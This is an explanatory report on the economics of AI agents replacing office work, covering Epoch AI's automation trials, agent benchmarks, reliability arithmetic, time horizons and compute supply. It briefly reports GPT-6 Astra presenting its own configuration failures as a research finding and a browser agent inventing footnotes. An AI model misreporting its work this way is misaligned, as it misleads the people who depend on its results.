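Epoch AI avoided some of these problems by using tasks from its own offices, where the people judging the results know what they need. In February 2026 one of its researchers, Anson Ho, tried to hand three of these tasks to AI. Claude Code built a working copy of an interactive website for an economic model, but many of the copy's numbers were wrong. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote an article, but after about 40 comments from Ho it still had so many small errors that he would rather have started again. ChatGPT's browser agent copied an article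 into the newsletter service Substack but invented the footnotes. Ho gave AI no more than a 10 percent chance of succeeding at each task by the end of the year.

In October, Epoch ran a larger test with 11 tasks in five areas: graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centers and the design of research projects (Mantell and Stewart 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Each of six models got roughly the information a new employee would get, along with a workspace and a Google account, and had one attempt at each task with no human help.

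In *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), graders checked the models' work against a list of requirements that they would apply to an employee's. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra did best, meeting 65 percent of the requirements on average. But Epoch would have rejected or asked for revisions to the work on every task if an employee had submitted it. The models may also have met mainly the easier requirements, so the score doesn't mean they could take over 65 percent of the work.

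The models did better on clearly defined work, such as coding and data analysis, than on work that called for judgment. In one task, GPT-6 Astra had to run a small experiment on other AI models. It set the limit on the length of their answers so low that 22 percent of the runs returned nothing, then presented these failures as an important finding about the models. Fable 5.1 had many examples of Epoch's graphics to learn from, but produced a chart with too much information. An inexperienced employee might make either mistake, but would probably show a colleague the work before finishing it.

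Epoch tested newer models in November. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) reports that none of the six models she tested met Epoch's standard for employees. Yet Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra had the two highest scores on Epoch's index of AI capabilities, which combines the results of many benchmarks.

These are small tests at one demanding research organization, and a firm with lower standards might have accepted more of the work. Epoch also removed a simple chart-making task from the October test because Fable 5.1 could usually do it acceptably on the first try. Keeping the task would presumably have raised the score. Epoch now partly automates chart-making in its daily work.

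Hong and colleagues argue that AI's economic effect has lagged because a person still has to find and fix each mistake in work that is 65 percent right, and that people hand a task over once a model reaches the required standard. If they are right, adoption might proceed as the chart task shows. Use could rise quickly after a long period in which improving scores seemed to make little difference, much as Aschenbrenner expected, but one task at a time.

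Agents can get parts of many tasks right but fully solve few of them. The Decoder's *New benchmark exposes how badly AI struggles with real knowledge work* covers AA-Briefcase, a set of 91 office tasks. Claude Fable 5 had the best overall score but fully solved only 3 percent of them. Weaker models overlooked whole files or produced unusable results. Stronger ones met the obvious requirements but missed details that required combining several sources, and a manager skimming the work would find those mistakes harder to spot than the weaker models' failures.

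### What the tests leave out

The Remote Labor Index omits projects in which a freelancer has to deal with the client, such as tutoring, and jobs that depend on a team, such as project management. Agents tested on it also don't have to find out what the client wants, because the briefs came from freelancers who had already finished the work and knew what information it required. Real clients often leave something out or change their minds after seeing a draft.

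Some of the omissions make agents look worse than they are. Mazeika and colleagues left out back-end programming, which is work on the parts of software that users don't see, because judges couldn't easily inspect it through a web page, but programming is one of the things agents do best. Agents in these tests also can't ask the client a question or revise their work after a complaint, as a freelancer usually can. Ho's 40 comments weren't enough to fix Claude's article in February, but newer models may make better use of feedback.

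None of the tests lasts long enough to show how an agent would perform after months of experience at a firm. Epoch gave its models the knowledge a new employee would have, so its scores don't measure how much an agent would improve by learning on the job.

EconoTimes' *ORGWorld Benchmark Finds AI Agents Struggle in Simulated Workdays* (2026) describes a test in which 18 models worked through simulated nine-hour days. Their responsibilities changed during the day, and they had to follow the organization's rules without constant direction. Claude Fable 5.2 completed 69.6 percent of the days and Gemini 4 Carbon 55.4 percent, while 13 of the models completed fewer than 20 percent. The best result suggests that people are no longer the only ones who can handle changing duties, but that model still failed to complete about 30 percent of its days, a rate most employers would not accept from a person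 for long.

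## Why a high success rate may not be enough to replace a job

An agent can be good at each step of a job and still usually fail at the whole job. Suppose that closing a company's monthly accounts takes 20 steps, such as downloading the bank statement and matching payments to invoices, and that a mistake in any step makes the final figures wrong. If an agent gets each step right 95 percent of the time, and its mistakes are independent, it gets all 20 right only about 36 percent of the time (0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36).

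| Success rate per step | 5 steps | 20 steps | 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 77% | 36% | 0.6% |
| 99% | 95% | 82% | 37% |
| 99.9% | 99.5% | 98% | 90% |

A job made of dependent steps is worth little if any one step fails, which is known as the *weakest-link effect*. Raising the success rate on each step from 95 to 99 percent might look minor on a test of single steps, but it more than doubles the share of months in which the accounts are right.

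Occasional failures matter more in some jobs than in others. A call center worker might take 50 calls a day, and a mistake on one doesn't affect the other 49. An agent that handles 95 percent of calls well therefore does 95 percent of the job well, and the firm can decide whether the complaints are acceptable.

### The O-ring model

The economist Michael Kremer built a theory on this arithmetic in "The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development" (1993). He named it after the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle *Challenger* in 1986, although thousands of other parts had worked. In his model, making a product takes n tasks, with one worker on each. A worker's quality, q, is the share of the product's value that on average survives that worker's task. Leaving out capital, output is

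Y = B × n × q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ

where B is output per worker if everyone does perfect work. Because the qualities multiply, a firm can't make up for one careless worker by hiring a second careless worker.

In this model, firms with the most careful staff have the most to lose from a mediocre agent and the most to gain from an excellent one. Suppose a product worth $1,000 needs ten tasks, and a firm replaces one worker of 99 percent quality with an agent of 90 percent quality. The product's expected value falls by $82 if the other nine workers are also at 99 percent, but by only $35 if they are at 90 percent.

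Gans and Goldfarb (2026), in *O-Ring Automation*, add that workers can spend the time they save on the tasks they still do. In a hypothetical example, a worker divides a 40-hour week equally among five tasks and does each at 90 percent quality, so the product keeps 59 percent of its full value. A machine can do any of the tasks at 85 percent quality. If it takes over one, the worker has two more hours for each of the other four. That might raise their quality only to 91 percent, in which case the product's value falls slightly, to 58 percent. If the machine takes over three, the worker has 20 hours for each of the remaining two. If that is enough to raise their quality to 99 percent, the product's value rises to 60 percent.

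The firm in this example would do best to automate nothing if the machine's quality is 84 percent, but to automate three tasks at once if it is 85 percent. One of the paper's main results is that firms may have to adopt automation in bundles, so use can jump even though the technology improves smoothly.

Gans and Goldfarb also find that partial automation can raise workers' incomes. When machines do most of a job well, its value depends more on how well people do the remaining tasks. Incomes may still not rise, because wages also depend on how many other people can do those tasks. Gans and Goldfarb conclude that exposure scores, which add up tasks as if they were independent, overstate how many workers AI will displace when tasks depend on one another.

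### How long a task agents can finish

The *time horizon* is the most widely used measure of how well agents complete long tasks. It is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled human takes, that a model completes half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR pays professionals to do a set of mostly software tasks and records how long they take. It then runs an agent six times on each task and fits a curve showing how the agent's chance of success falls as tasks get longer. The horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50 percent.

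Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that by November 2026, public models had horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks, and that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. These hours measure how long the tasks take human professionals, and agents are typically several times faster on tasks they complete. The professionals were new to each project, so someone who already knew the code might need much less time.

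The trend in time horizons is more certain than the horizon of any one model. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives an estimate of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) varied how the analysis treats human task times and found that the doubling time never changed by more than 10 percent. But a systematic error in those task times as large as the typical difference between people would make the horizons 2.3 times longer or shorter.

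Employers usually want far more than a 50 percent chance of success. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a simple way to estimate how long a task an agent can do at higher success rates. He assumed that an agent has the same chance of failing in each minute of the task, measured in human time. Its chance of success then halves with every additional horizon's worth of work, much as a radioactive substance decays. If T is the 50 percent horizon, the horizon for a success rate p is

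T × ln(p) / ln(0.5)

For a model with a 27-hour horizon at 50 percent success, this gives a horizon of 8.7 hours at 80 percent and just under 24 minutes at 99 percent. By the same reasoning, an agent that can do a day's work can't necessarily do two days' work, because a 50 percent chance of completing the first day leaves a 25 percent chance of completing both.

The same formula can be used to estimate how long agents will take to become more reliable. In 2025, when horizons were doubling every seven months, Ord calculated that agents would reach 99 percent success on tasks of a given length about four years after they reached 50 percent. If horizons double every 3.6 months, the wait is about 22 months. The delay may therefore be getting shorter, even if reliability remains far behind.

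### Where the constant-failure model fits

Ord's model is simpler than METR's own curve but fitted METR's early data roughly as well. Given Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 50 percent horizon of 59 minutes, Ord's model predicts an 80 percent horizon of 19 minutes, compared with METR's estimate of 15.

A constant failure rate fits newer models less well. METR's first estimates of Opus 4.6's time horizons, in February 2026, were 14.5 hours at 50 percent success and about one hour at 80 percent, where a constant failure rate predicts almost five. Zhao (2026) reports in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* that Ord himself has since concluded that agents probably don't have a constant failure rate, and that their risk of failing seems to decline as a task goes on.

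A more flexible formula makes the chance of success on a task of length t equal to 0.5 raised to the power (t/T)^k. Ord's model is the case where k is 1. An analysis by Hamilton, which Zhao cites, found values between 0.6 and 0.9 for leading models. Applied to a 27-hour horizon, they give these results:

| Success rate required | Constant failure rate (k = 1) | k between 0.6 and 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
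| 50% | 27 hours | 27 hours |
| 80% | 8.7 hours | 4.1 to 7.7 hours |
| 90% | 4.1 hours | 1.2 to 3.3 hours |
| 99% | 23.5 minutes | 1.4 to 15 minutes |

On these figures, Ord's model overestimated how reliably agents complete short tasks and underestimated their success on very long ones, where success falls more slowly than he assumed. The 99 percent row is the least trustworthy. METR doesn't publish a 99 percent horizon because measuring one would require many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could distort the result.

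Zhao shows that we can't tell from the curve whether agents become less likely to fail as they get further into a task, because it would look the same if each task had a constant failure rate but some tasks were harder than others. The evidence suggests that tasks do differ greatly in difficulty. When METR tested GPT-5 on tasks near its horizon of about two hours, the model succeeded every time on roughly a third of them, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

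If an agent always succeeds on some kinds of task, a firm can find out which ones and delegate them. The firm would have to check everything if the agent instead failed at random on half of all tasks.

Multiplying the success rates of individual steps can also make a long job look easier than it is. Zhao gave two AI models a task in which every step could be checked, then asked for twice as many steps. In all four experiments, the models became less accurate even on the early steps that both versions shared. Longer lists of material in the instructions seemed to explain the largest part of the drop. A success rate measured in short trials may therefore not hold when the same step is part of a longer job.

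Outside software, the Remote Labor Index found that success did not decline with task length, so neither formula describes freelance work in general. Even within AI research, success varies greatly with the type of work. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents completed without help 46 percent of research tasks lasting two to four hours. They completed 79 percent of checks on training runs but failed 75 percent of complex inference-related coding tasks.

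Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that benchmark horizons greatly exaggerate what agents can do in real work. He found that, for the same models, 80 percent horizons estimated from METR's data were 33 times as long as on OpenAI's internal tasks and 41 times as long as on Google's. The METR-based estimates are other people's extrapolations from a general index of AI capabilities, not METR's own, so the extrapolation may explain some of the gap. Critics also object that some of the internal tasks may have been impossible, which would lower even a capable agent's success rate. Still, only enormous extrapolation errors could explain a gap that large, and real work is messier than METR's self-contained, automatically scored tasks.

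### When delegation pays

An agent doesn't need a high success rate to save money if failures are cheap to find and fix. Suppose a firm gives a project to an agent, checks the result, and has a person redo the project if the agent has failed. Let A be the agent's cost, C the cost of checking, p the agent's success rate and H the cost of having a person do the project. The expected cost of delegating is

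A + C + (1 − p)H

This is less than H, the cost of not using the agent, only if

A + C < pH

The right-hand side is the human labor that the agent saves on average.

A firm might pay a person $600 for a project or give an agent a $150 budget to attempt it, figures close to those for Claude Fable 5 on the Remote Labor Index. At the model's success rate of 15.8 percent, the agent would save an average of about $95 in human labor per project, so the firm would lose $55 per project even if checking were free. At a 50 percent success rate, the average labor saving is $300, so delegation pays if checking costs less than $150. With free checking, the firm breaks even at 25 percent.

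But the $150 was only a cap. If the agent cost $60 on average, delegation would save money even at 15.8 percent, as long as checking cost less than $35. At the freelancers' rate of roughly $22 an hour, $35 pays for just over an hour and a half of work, which may be too little to inspect an animation or a set of building plans properly.

The formula treats failed work as worthless, but a person can often repair it. If repairs cost 70 percent as much as starting again, the agent saves something even when it fails. At a success rate of 15.8 percent and the full $150, the firm could then afford up to $96 for checking. But some failures, such as the article Claude wrote for Epoch AI, are harder to repair than to redo.

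The formula also assumes that the checker catches every failure. Suppose the agent succeeds half the time, the checker misses one failure in ten, and each missed failure costs the firm $2,000 in refunds and lost business. Missed failures then add $100 to the average cost of a project and leave only $50 for checking. For work where a missed mistake could cost millions, the agent's fee hardly matters.

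An agent can also save a firm money without replacing a job. With a $20 agent, $100 of checking and a 50 percent success rate, the average project costs $420 instead of $600. The firm saves 30 percent, but people still check every project and redo half of them. They become unnecessary only when failures are so rare, or so harmless, that checking costs more than it saves. If an undetected failure costs $2,000 and the agent fails 1 percent of the time, a firm should stop checking once a check costs more than $20. Agents could spread widely as tools well before they replace whole jobs.

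### How Princeton researchers measured reliability

A success rate also doesn't show whether a firm can predict when an agent will fail. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, first released in February 2026 and later revised) measures this using ideas from aviation and nuclear safety, with twelve metrics in four groups. The researchers tested 15 models, released over about two years, on two sets of tasks. GAIA has 165 problems that involve browsing the web and handling files. τ-bench simulates customer service, and the researchers used 26 of its airline tasks that others had checked for errors.

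| Dimension | How they tested it | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Ran each task five times | Low for all models. Agents that could solve a task often failed on another run |
| Robustness | Reworded the instructions, changed data formats and made tools fail | Most models coped with faults and new formats, but many did worse after rewording |
| Predictability | Asked agents how confident they were in their finished work | Confidence came closer to real success rates, but on GAIA newer models were no better at telling successes from failures |
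| Safety | Had an AI look for broken rules | Newer models broke fewer. Wrong charges and refunds were the most common violation |

Rabanser and colleagues conclude that agents' reliability has lagged behind their accuracy. Overall reliability scores improved moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA. The researchers left safety out of the overall score because an average could hide rare disasters. Two of them, Kapoor and Narayanan, have argued that diffusion will be slow, and the result supports their case.

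Part of the lag comes from how the study defines reliability. Its score for consistent results on a task is (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs that succeed. An agent that always fails scores a perfect 1, while one that succeeds four times out of five scores only 0.36. The score therefore falls when models go from never solving a task to usually solving it, even though they have become more useful to a firm.

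The results on wording and confidence are harder to dismiss. An agent that handles "cancel my subscription" but fails on "end my plan" would be hard to use with customers. If agents could flag their wrong results, firms could check only those and C would shrink. But 26 airline tasks are a small sample, the researchers tried only one agent set-up on each benchmark, and the newest models they tested, such as GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, are weaker than the best models of December 2026.

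Rabanser and colleagues recommend demanding more reliability from agents that act alone than from agents whose work a person approves. They suggest that coding assistants have spread widely despite their mistakes because people review their work.

### Retries, checkers and fallible people

The calculations for dependent steps assume that an agent never recovers from a mistake. But agents can check their work and try again, and a moderate improvement in catching mistakes can raise the success rate as much as a large reduction in the number of errors made. Suppose the agent closing the monthly accounts notices and fixes four out of five of its errors. Its success rate per step rises from 95 to 99 percent, and its chance of closing the accounts correctly from 36 to 82 percent.

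Repeating a whole task helps less when an agent tends to fail on the same tasks each time. An agent with an independent 50 percent chance on each attempt would succeed at least once in three attempts 87.5 percent of the time. GPT-5's attempts were far from independent. An agent that always solves a third of the tasks, never solves another third and has an even chance on each attempt at the rest would also have a 50 percent success rate on a single attempt, but three attempts would raise it only to about 63 percent, and more attempts could never raise it above 67. Someone also has to recognize the successful attempt. Programmers can often run automated tests, but an architect's client has to look at the plans.

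A second agent can do some of the checking. If two checkers each miss 20 percent of errors independently, only 4 percent get past both. If they miss the same errors, the second adds nothing. On the Remote Labor Index, a critic agent improved the work, but the automated judge rated work much too highly. Agents are therefore most promising as checkers where they can test the result against something external, such as a bank balance that has to match.

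People make mistakes too, so an agent only needs to match the person it would replace. In METR's early data, people succeeded on about half of the tasks that took around an hour and a half. METR leaves out people's failed attempts when it estimates how long a task takes. ErnestScribbler found that counting them would raise the models' time horizons by 28 to 47 percent.

But Ord noticed that people's success rate fell more slowly on long tasks than a constant failure rate predicts. It was 50 percent at an hour and a half and should have dropped to about 6 percent at 12 hours, but it was still above 20 percent. This may be because people are better at recovering from earlier mistakes. However, mixing the results of strong and weak workers would produce the same pattern, so this isn't clear evidence of a human advantage.

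An employer needs to compare an agent with its own staff and the checks it already has. A firm whose clerks get 5 percent of invoices wrong has no reason to demand 99.9 percent accuracy from an agent. But it does need to catch the agent's mistakes, and it designed its checks for human mistakes. A supervisor who knows that tired clerks swap digits may not think to look for an invoice that the agent made up.

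## How many AI workers the available chips can run, and at what cost

A firm that hires an agent doesn't need a new machine, but the agent's provider needs part of an AI chip in a data center for every agent at work. Someone has to make, house and power those chips. The supply of chips, data centers and power therefore limits *inference*, which means running a trained model to do work rather than training it. How fast agents can spread depends partly on how fast companies can raise that limit.

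### The equipment behind the agents

Investment in AI data centers, hardware and networking reached 1.4 percent of US GDP in the first quarter of 2026, up from 0.7 percent, according to Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI*. Epoch AI estimates that one data center Amazon built for Anthropic cost about $35 billion and can draw about 1.1 gigawatts. A million US homes use roughly that much power. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reports that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023.

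Even so, moving this expense from users to providers helps diffusion. Someone had to persuade a factory owner before installing a motor, but a provider can build a data center before customers decide to use it. The same chip can also serve a bank in New York and, a few hours later, a shop in Singapore. But because customers share the same chips, a shortage affects them all at once.

The companies with the best-known agents could also run more of them without waiting for new chips, by renting chips that other companies now use for something else. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI used only 20 to 30 percent of the world's AI computing power in 2025.

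### Epoch's count of possible agents

In October 2026 Epoch AI estimated how many agents the world's chips could soon run. Li and Bye (2026), in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, summarize the method:

1. Estimate how much high-bandwidth memory manufacturers will ship from 2025 through 2027. This memory feeds data to AI chips very quickly, and Epoch considers it the bottleneck in making them.
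2. Work out how many chips that memory could supply, counted in units of Nvidia's GB300.
3. Multiply by the number of agents each chip can run at once. Epoch counts a top model working without a break on one session, as in Claude Code or Codex, as one agent.

The available chips could run between 33 million and 171 million agents using the most capable models. With DeepSeek V4 Pro, an efficient Chinese model, they could run about 1.9 billion, which Stewart (*The Epoch Brief*, October 8, 2026) describes as the upper bound.

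Agents can run around the clock, so Epoch converts these numbers into full-time employees by hours worked. An agent running all 168 hours of the week works as much as 4.2 employees who each work about 40. At that rate, 33 to 171 million agents would work as many hours as about 140 to 720 million full-time employees, and the cheaper agents would work as many hours as up to 8 billion. For comparison, the US has about 100 million knowledge workers.

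But an hour of an agent's time isn't worth the same as an hour of a person's. None of the models in Epoch's November test met Epoch's standard for employees, though agents often work faster than people. *How Many Digital Employees Can Global Compute Power Support?* (2026) estimates that the world's computing power can support only 6.8 million agents, but that they could write as much code and as many documents as 68 to 680 million people. In ordinary desktop software, where an agent has to click through menus, its estimate is that agents would be no faster than people.

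### The assumptions that matter most

The number of agents a chip can run depends heavily on how much text each agent has to keep track of. Models read and write in *tokens*, pieces of text that average about three-quarters of an English word. For every token an agent writes, the chip has to read from memory both the model itself and a record of everything the agent has seen so far. A provider can read the model once for hundreds of agents at a time, so that step adds little work per agent, but the chip has to read each agent's record separately.

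Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) works through an example with Kimi K2.6, a large open model from the Chinese company Moonshot. The record for 8,000 tokens takes up about 280 megabytes, so the record for 128,000 tokens takes up about 4.5 gigabytes. Epoch estimated how much text 3.4 million of Nvidia's newest chips could produce at the end of 2025. Dividing its totals by the number of chips, and by the 35 tokens per second that it treats as the slowest acceptable speed, gives the number of agents per chip:

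| Text the agent reads for each request | Tokens written per second, all chips | Agents per chip |
|---|---|---|
| 8,000 tokens | 20 billion | About 170 |
| 25,000 tokens | 6 billion | About 50 |
| 128,000 tokens | 500 million | About 4 |

An agent working with a long contract and a month of emails in its context can use as much of a chip as 40 agents answering short questions. The average coding request is around 25,000 tokens, but long coding sessions can reach several hundred thousand. If agents take over longer projects, each chip will support fewer of them unless the software improves.

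Epoch also counts all of the hardware as running agents, although AI companies need much of it to train models and run experiments. When Epoch estimates revenue, it conservatively assumes that 20 percent of the computing power serves paying customers. If 20 percent of the hardware ran agents, there would be about 7 to 34 million of them, working as many hours as 28 to 144 million employees. Twenty-eight million is well short of the number of US knowledge workers, but another year or so of growth at the recent rate would close the gap.

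The factor of 4.2 applies only to work that can be done at any hour, such as matching invoices. Agents that answer customers' calls or attend meetings are mostly needed when people are awake. If all the agents' work had to happen during one country's office hours, 33 million agents would replace the hours of 33 million employees, not 140 million. Serving several time zones would recover some of the difference.

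The estimates also have wide ranges. In an earlier estimate, which it called speculative, Epoch AI calculated that a company like OpenAI had enough hardware to run about 7 million digital workers, with a 90 percent confidence interval from 400,000 to around 300 million. Such estimates can show that the supply of agents will probably be large compared with the office workforce, but they are much too rough to show in which year it will be large enough.

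Epoch isn't sure there will be enough work for all these agents. If the leading developers' revenue keeps growing fivefold a year, it will reach an annual rate of roughly $1 trillion by the end of 2027. At current prices, selling even 20 percent of the computing power would bring in $2.6 to $5.3 trillion. So either demand will have to grow faster than it has so far, or prices will have to fall, or some of the capacity will go to other uses. Li and Bye leave open the possibility of a glut.

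### Why bills rise while prices fall

Roodman (2026), in *The plunging price of thought*, found that the cost of reaching a given score on five benchmarks had fallen by about 47 percent per quarter since 2023. At that rate, the cost falls about thirteenfold per year (0.53⁴ ≈ 0.08). For example, in January 2025, OpenAI's o3 model could score 75 percent on a hard science exam for about 30 cents per question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna could do as well for 0.04 cents per question.

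Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, calculate that AI has become cheaper 18 times as fast as lithium batteries have, and 54 times as fast as electricity did in the century up to 1973. Their benchmarks cover mathematics, science and games such as chess, so the price of competent office work may have fallen at a different rate. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, used a wider set of tests that included software engineering, and found that prices fell by a factor of five to ten per year.

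These rates measure how fast the lowest price for a fixed result falls. A firm gets the full saving only if it keeps switching to the cheapest model that is good enough, and it would have to vet each new one. In *The Price of Intelligence*, Zhu (2026) studied more than 3,000 models and found that the price of any one model fell by only about 10 percent a year. Adjusted for quality, prices fell by about 52 percent a year, which is fast for most products but far slower than thirteenfold. The quality-adjusted estimate is sensitive to the choice of benchmarks. When Zhu excluded those whose questions models may have seen in training, the estimated rate of decline changed by two-thirds of its original value.

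Zhu also found that the price per completed task had stopped falling. "Thinking" models use more tokens than others, and their use of tokens grew faster than the price per token fell. A firm's bill is the product of three numbers:

bill = price per token × tokens per task × number of tasks

Suppose a firm gave an AI 1,000 short tasks last year at $1 each. At Roodman's rate, the same work would now cost about $77. But newer agents can handle whole projects, so the firm may now give the best one 2,000 projects at $5 each, for a total of $10,000. Its bill has grown tenfold even though the price of the original tasks has fallen by more than 90 percent. This is one way firms end up spending more on agents than they planned.

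A project costs more than a short task because it takes more steps, and Epoch AI points out that this cost recurs with every project. A developer can spread the cost of training a model over all its users, but each user's project needs its own inference. Agents also reread their instructions and earlier work. *AI agents use 5x more tokens than humans as cached prompts explode* (Downing, 2026) reports that agents account for 7.3 trillion tokens and people for 1.4 trillion on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models. *AgentX* (Quilici, Shan and Ibarra, 2026) reports that long agent sessions now make up most of the traffic on commercial AI systems, and that OpenAI's business customers began spending more on agents than on ChatGPT in April 2026.

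### Whether demand is outrunning supply

The supply of AI computing power is growing fast compared with earlier machines. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold per year since 2024, according to You in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*. Li estimates in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that the capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while raw computing power grew 2.6-fold. Li's capacity measure also counts memory and the links between chips, which have improved more than processors. Agents with long records depend on both.

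In May 2026, however, Epoch argued that demand was growing even faster. The number of tokens Google processes had been rising about tenfold a year, and so had one estimate of the total for all providers. Epoch put inference capacity growth at 3.4-fold a year. If both trends held, demand would almost triple relative to supply every year, so even a tenfold surplus of capacity would be gone in a little over two years. With Li's later figure of 4.6-fold growth, the surplus would last about three years.

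Epoch estimated existing demand from the heaviest users. Meta's 85,000 employees used 60 trillion tokens in one month, and Apple reportedly let some of its engineers use up to $300 worth of tokens a day. The world has about 30 million software engineers, and in a 2025 survey about 47 percent of developers used AI daily. If all the daily users matched the rates at Meta or Apple, they would need between 200 million and 4 billion output tokens per second. The chips in Epoch's example, about 40 percent of the world's supply, could meet that demand for short requests, but could supply only 500 million tokens per second for requests of 128,000 tokens.

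The tenfold figure is the weakest part of this argument, as Epoch partly acknowledges. It counts every token equally, whether a small model generated it for a search summary or a large one for a programmer. Many of the extra tokens come from agents rereading text, which costs the provider much less than processing it the first time because the chip can reuse saved results. The chips' workload has therefore probably grown more slowly than the token count.

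There were clear signs of a shortage of computing power in spring 2026. According to Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch—and how will it affect chatbots?*, Anthropic counted subscribers' sessions more heavily against their limits at busy hours, and OpenAI began closing its video generator Sora while use of its coding agent surged. In November, Epoch AI's *AI chips* still described demand as exceeding supply.

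A shortage in 2026 and a glut in 2028 are both possible, because companies have to order capacity long before they know how much they will sell. *The Compute Crunch* quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, explaining that the company's revenue had grown tenfold each year, while data centers take a year or two to build. A company that orders enough for another tenfold rise will have half its capacity unused if sales rise only fivefold, and one that orders too little will have to turn customers away. In a memo, OpenAI accused Anthropic of making a "strategic misstep" by not securing enough computing power.

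Epoch expects a shortage to raise the price of the largest models and everyday users to move to smaller ones. Small models soon match the large models of a year earlier, so those users wouldn't necessarily notice a decline. A shortage would mainly slow the spread of the agents that come closest to replacing an employee, because these tend to need the largest models and the longest records.

### What could slow construction

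Memory is the most immediate limit. Three companies, SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, dominate the market, and new factories take years to build. Parekh (2026), in the newsletter *AI*, expects the shortage to last a few years and notes that the US government was considering tariffs on memory. Epoch's count of agents starts from memory shipments, so a shortfall in shipments would directly reduce the number of agents.

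A finished chip also needs a building and a power supply. The record size for a data center has doubled every seven months since August 2024, and the largest sites now need about as much electricity as the homes in a big city. Epoch's estimate covers the chips that manufacturers could make by the end of 2027, but Epoch warns that slow construction could delay their use.

Some of the delay may come from voters. On November 3, 2026, they sided against data centers in nearly every local ballot measure about them, according to Political Wire's "Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure" (November 2026), which cites CNBC's count of 41 measures in 10 states. Opponents worried about utility bills, water use and air pollution. Agents can do office work from almost any distance, so a town that refuses a data center can still use them, and the developer can build elsewhere. The votes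 are so more likely to delay projects and raise their cost than to cap the number of agents. That could change if many states passed similar limits, since places with enough land and power are already hard to find.

Financing may be a more serious risk. OpenAI's adjusted operating loss in the third quarter of 2026 was $10.9 billion, more than its revenue, according to The Next Web. On November 5 technology stocks had their worst day in a year, which Reuters attributed partly to doubts about financing and the returns on AI spending ("Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day in a year," November 2026). Providers can build ahead of demand only while investors expect the demand to come. If firms adopt agents slowly for a few years, investors may stop paying for the data centers that faster adoption would later require.

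If capacity keeps growing by a factor of 4.6 a year, it will increase almost a hundredfold in three years. Even if it only doubled each year, the same increase would take less than seven years. These limits on equipment could therefore hold agents back for several years, but they would not cause a delay of decades like the forty years that electricity took.

### An agent's hour and a person's hour

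Based on Epoch's figures, an agent would cost roughly $7.60 an hour with Claude Opus 4.7 or $1.50 with Kimi K2.6. Epoch calculated that Apple's $300 a day would pay for about 5 million output tokens from Opus or 25 million from Kimi, including the cost of the text the model reads. That is $60 or $12 per million output tokens, and an agent writing 35 tokens per second produces 126,000 in an hour.

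The freelancers behind the Remote Labor Index earned roughly $22 an hour, and a $60,000 salary is about $29 per hour worked, before benefits and office space. Both agents cost much less, but the estimate assumes a record of 25,000 tokens. With a record of 128,000 tokens, Kimi's cost would rise to nearly $6 an hour.

The strongest agents may cost far more. If Epoch's revenue estimate of $2.6 to $5.3 trillion came from 7 to 34 million agents running all year, each agent would cost between $9 an hour (lowest revenue, most agents) and $92 an hour (highest revenue, fewest agents). At the top of that range, an agent would cost more per hour than most office workers.

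Speed and success rate matter as much as the hourly price. An agent that does four hours of human work in one hour and succeeds half the time would cost about $3.80 per useful hour of work at a price of $7.60 an hour, and $46 at $92 an hour. Checking the work may cost more than running the cheaper agent, since half an hour of a $22-an-hour freelancer's time costs $11. A firm using a mid-priced agent would therefore save more from an agent whose work needed less checking than from cheaper chips.

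The price of computing matters more when computing is scarce, because providers could then raise prices until some customers stopped buying. Those who save the least by using agents would stop first. If the price of an Opus agent tripled to about $23 an hour, a firm might replace it with a $22 freelancer who needs no checking, while a firm that pays programmers $100 an hour would keep using the agent. A shortage would therefore shift agents from routine clerical work to highly paid work such as programming, even if they were better at the clerical work.

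## How business software spreads, and what bundling changes

Business software is a closer comparison for agents than electricity is. Firms could run much of it on computers they already owned, and for about 25 years they have been able to rent some of it over the internet without installing anything. It still took decades to spread. Microsoft and Google can add agents to products that hundreds of millions of people already use at work, an advantage that most of this software lacked.

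### Planning systems, customer records and the cloud

*Enterprise resource planning* (ERP) software links a firm's purchasing, stock, sales, finance and staff records, so when a salesperson enters an order, the warehouse and the accountants see it too. In 1992 the German company SAP released R/3, which made such systems popular. *Customer relationship management* (CRM) software tracks customers, their complaints and possible sales. Salesforce began selling it over the internet around 2000. *Cloud computing* means renting software, storage or computing power online, and Amazon opened its first big cloud services in 2006.

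Eurostat, the European Union's statistics office, surveys firms with at least ten workers about all three. The figures below come from its *E-business integration* (2024), *Larger enterprises used more e-business apps in 2025* (2026) and *Digitalisation in Europe* (2026). Earlier cloud figures come from Cyprus Mail's *Cyprus enterprises keep pace with EU shift to cloud services* (2026). "Smaller" means firms with 10 to 49 workers in the first two rows and 10 to 249 in the others.

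| Technology | Share of all EU firms | Smaller firms, 2025 | Large firms, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning software (ERP) | 37.9% (2021), 43.3% (2023) | 41% | 89% |
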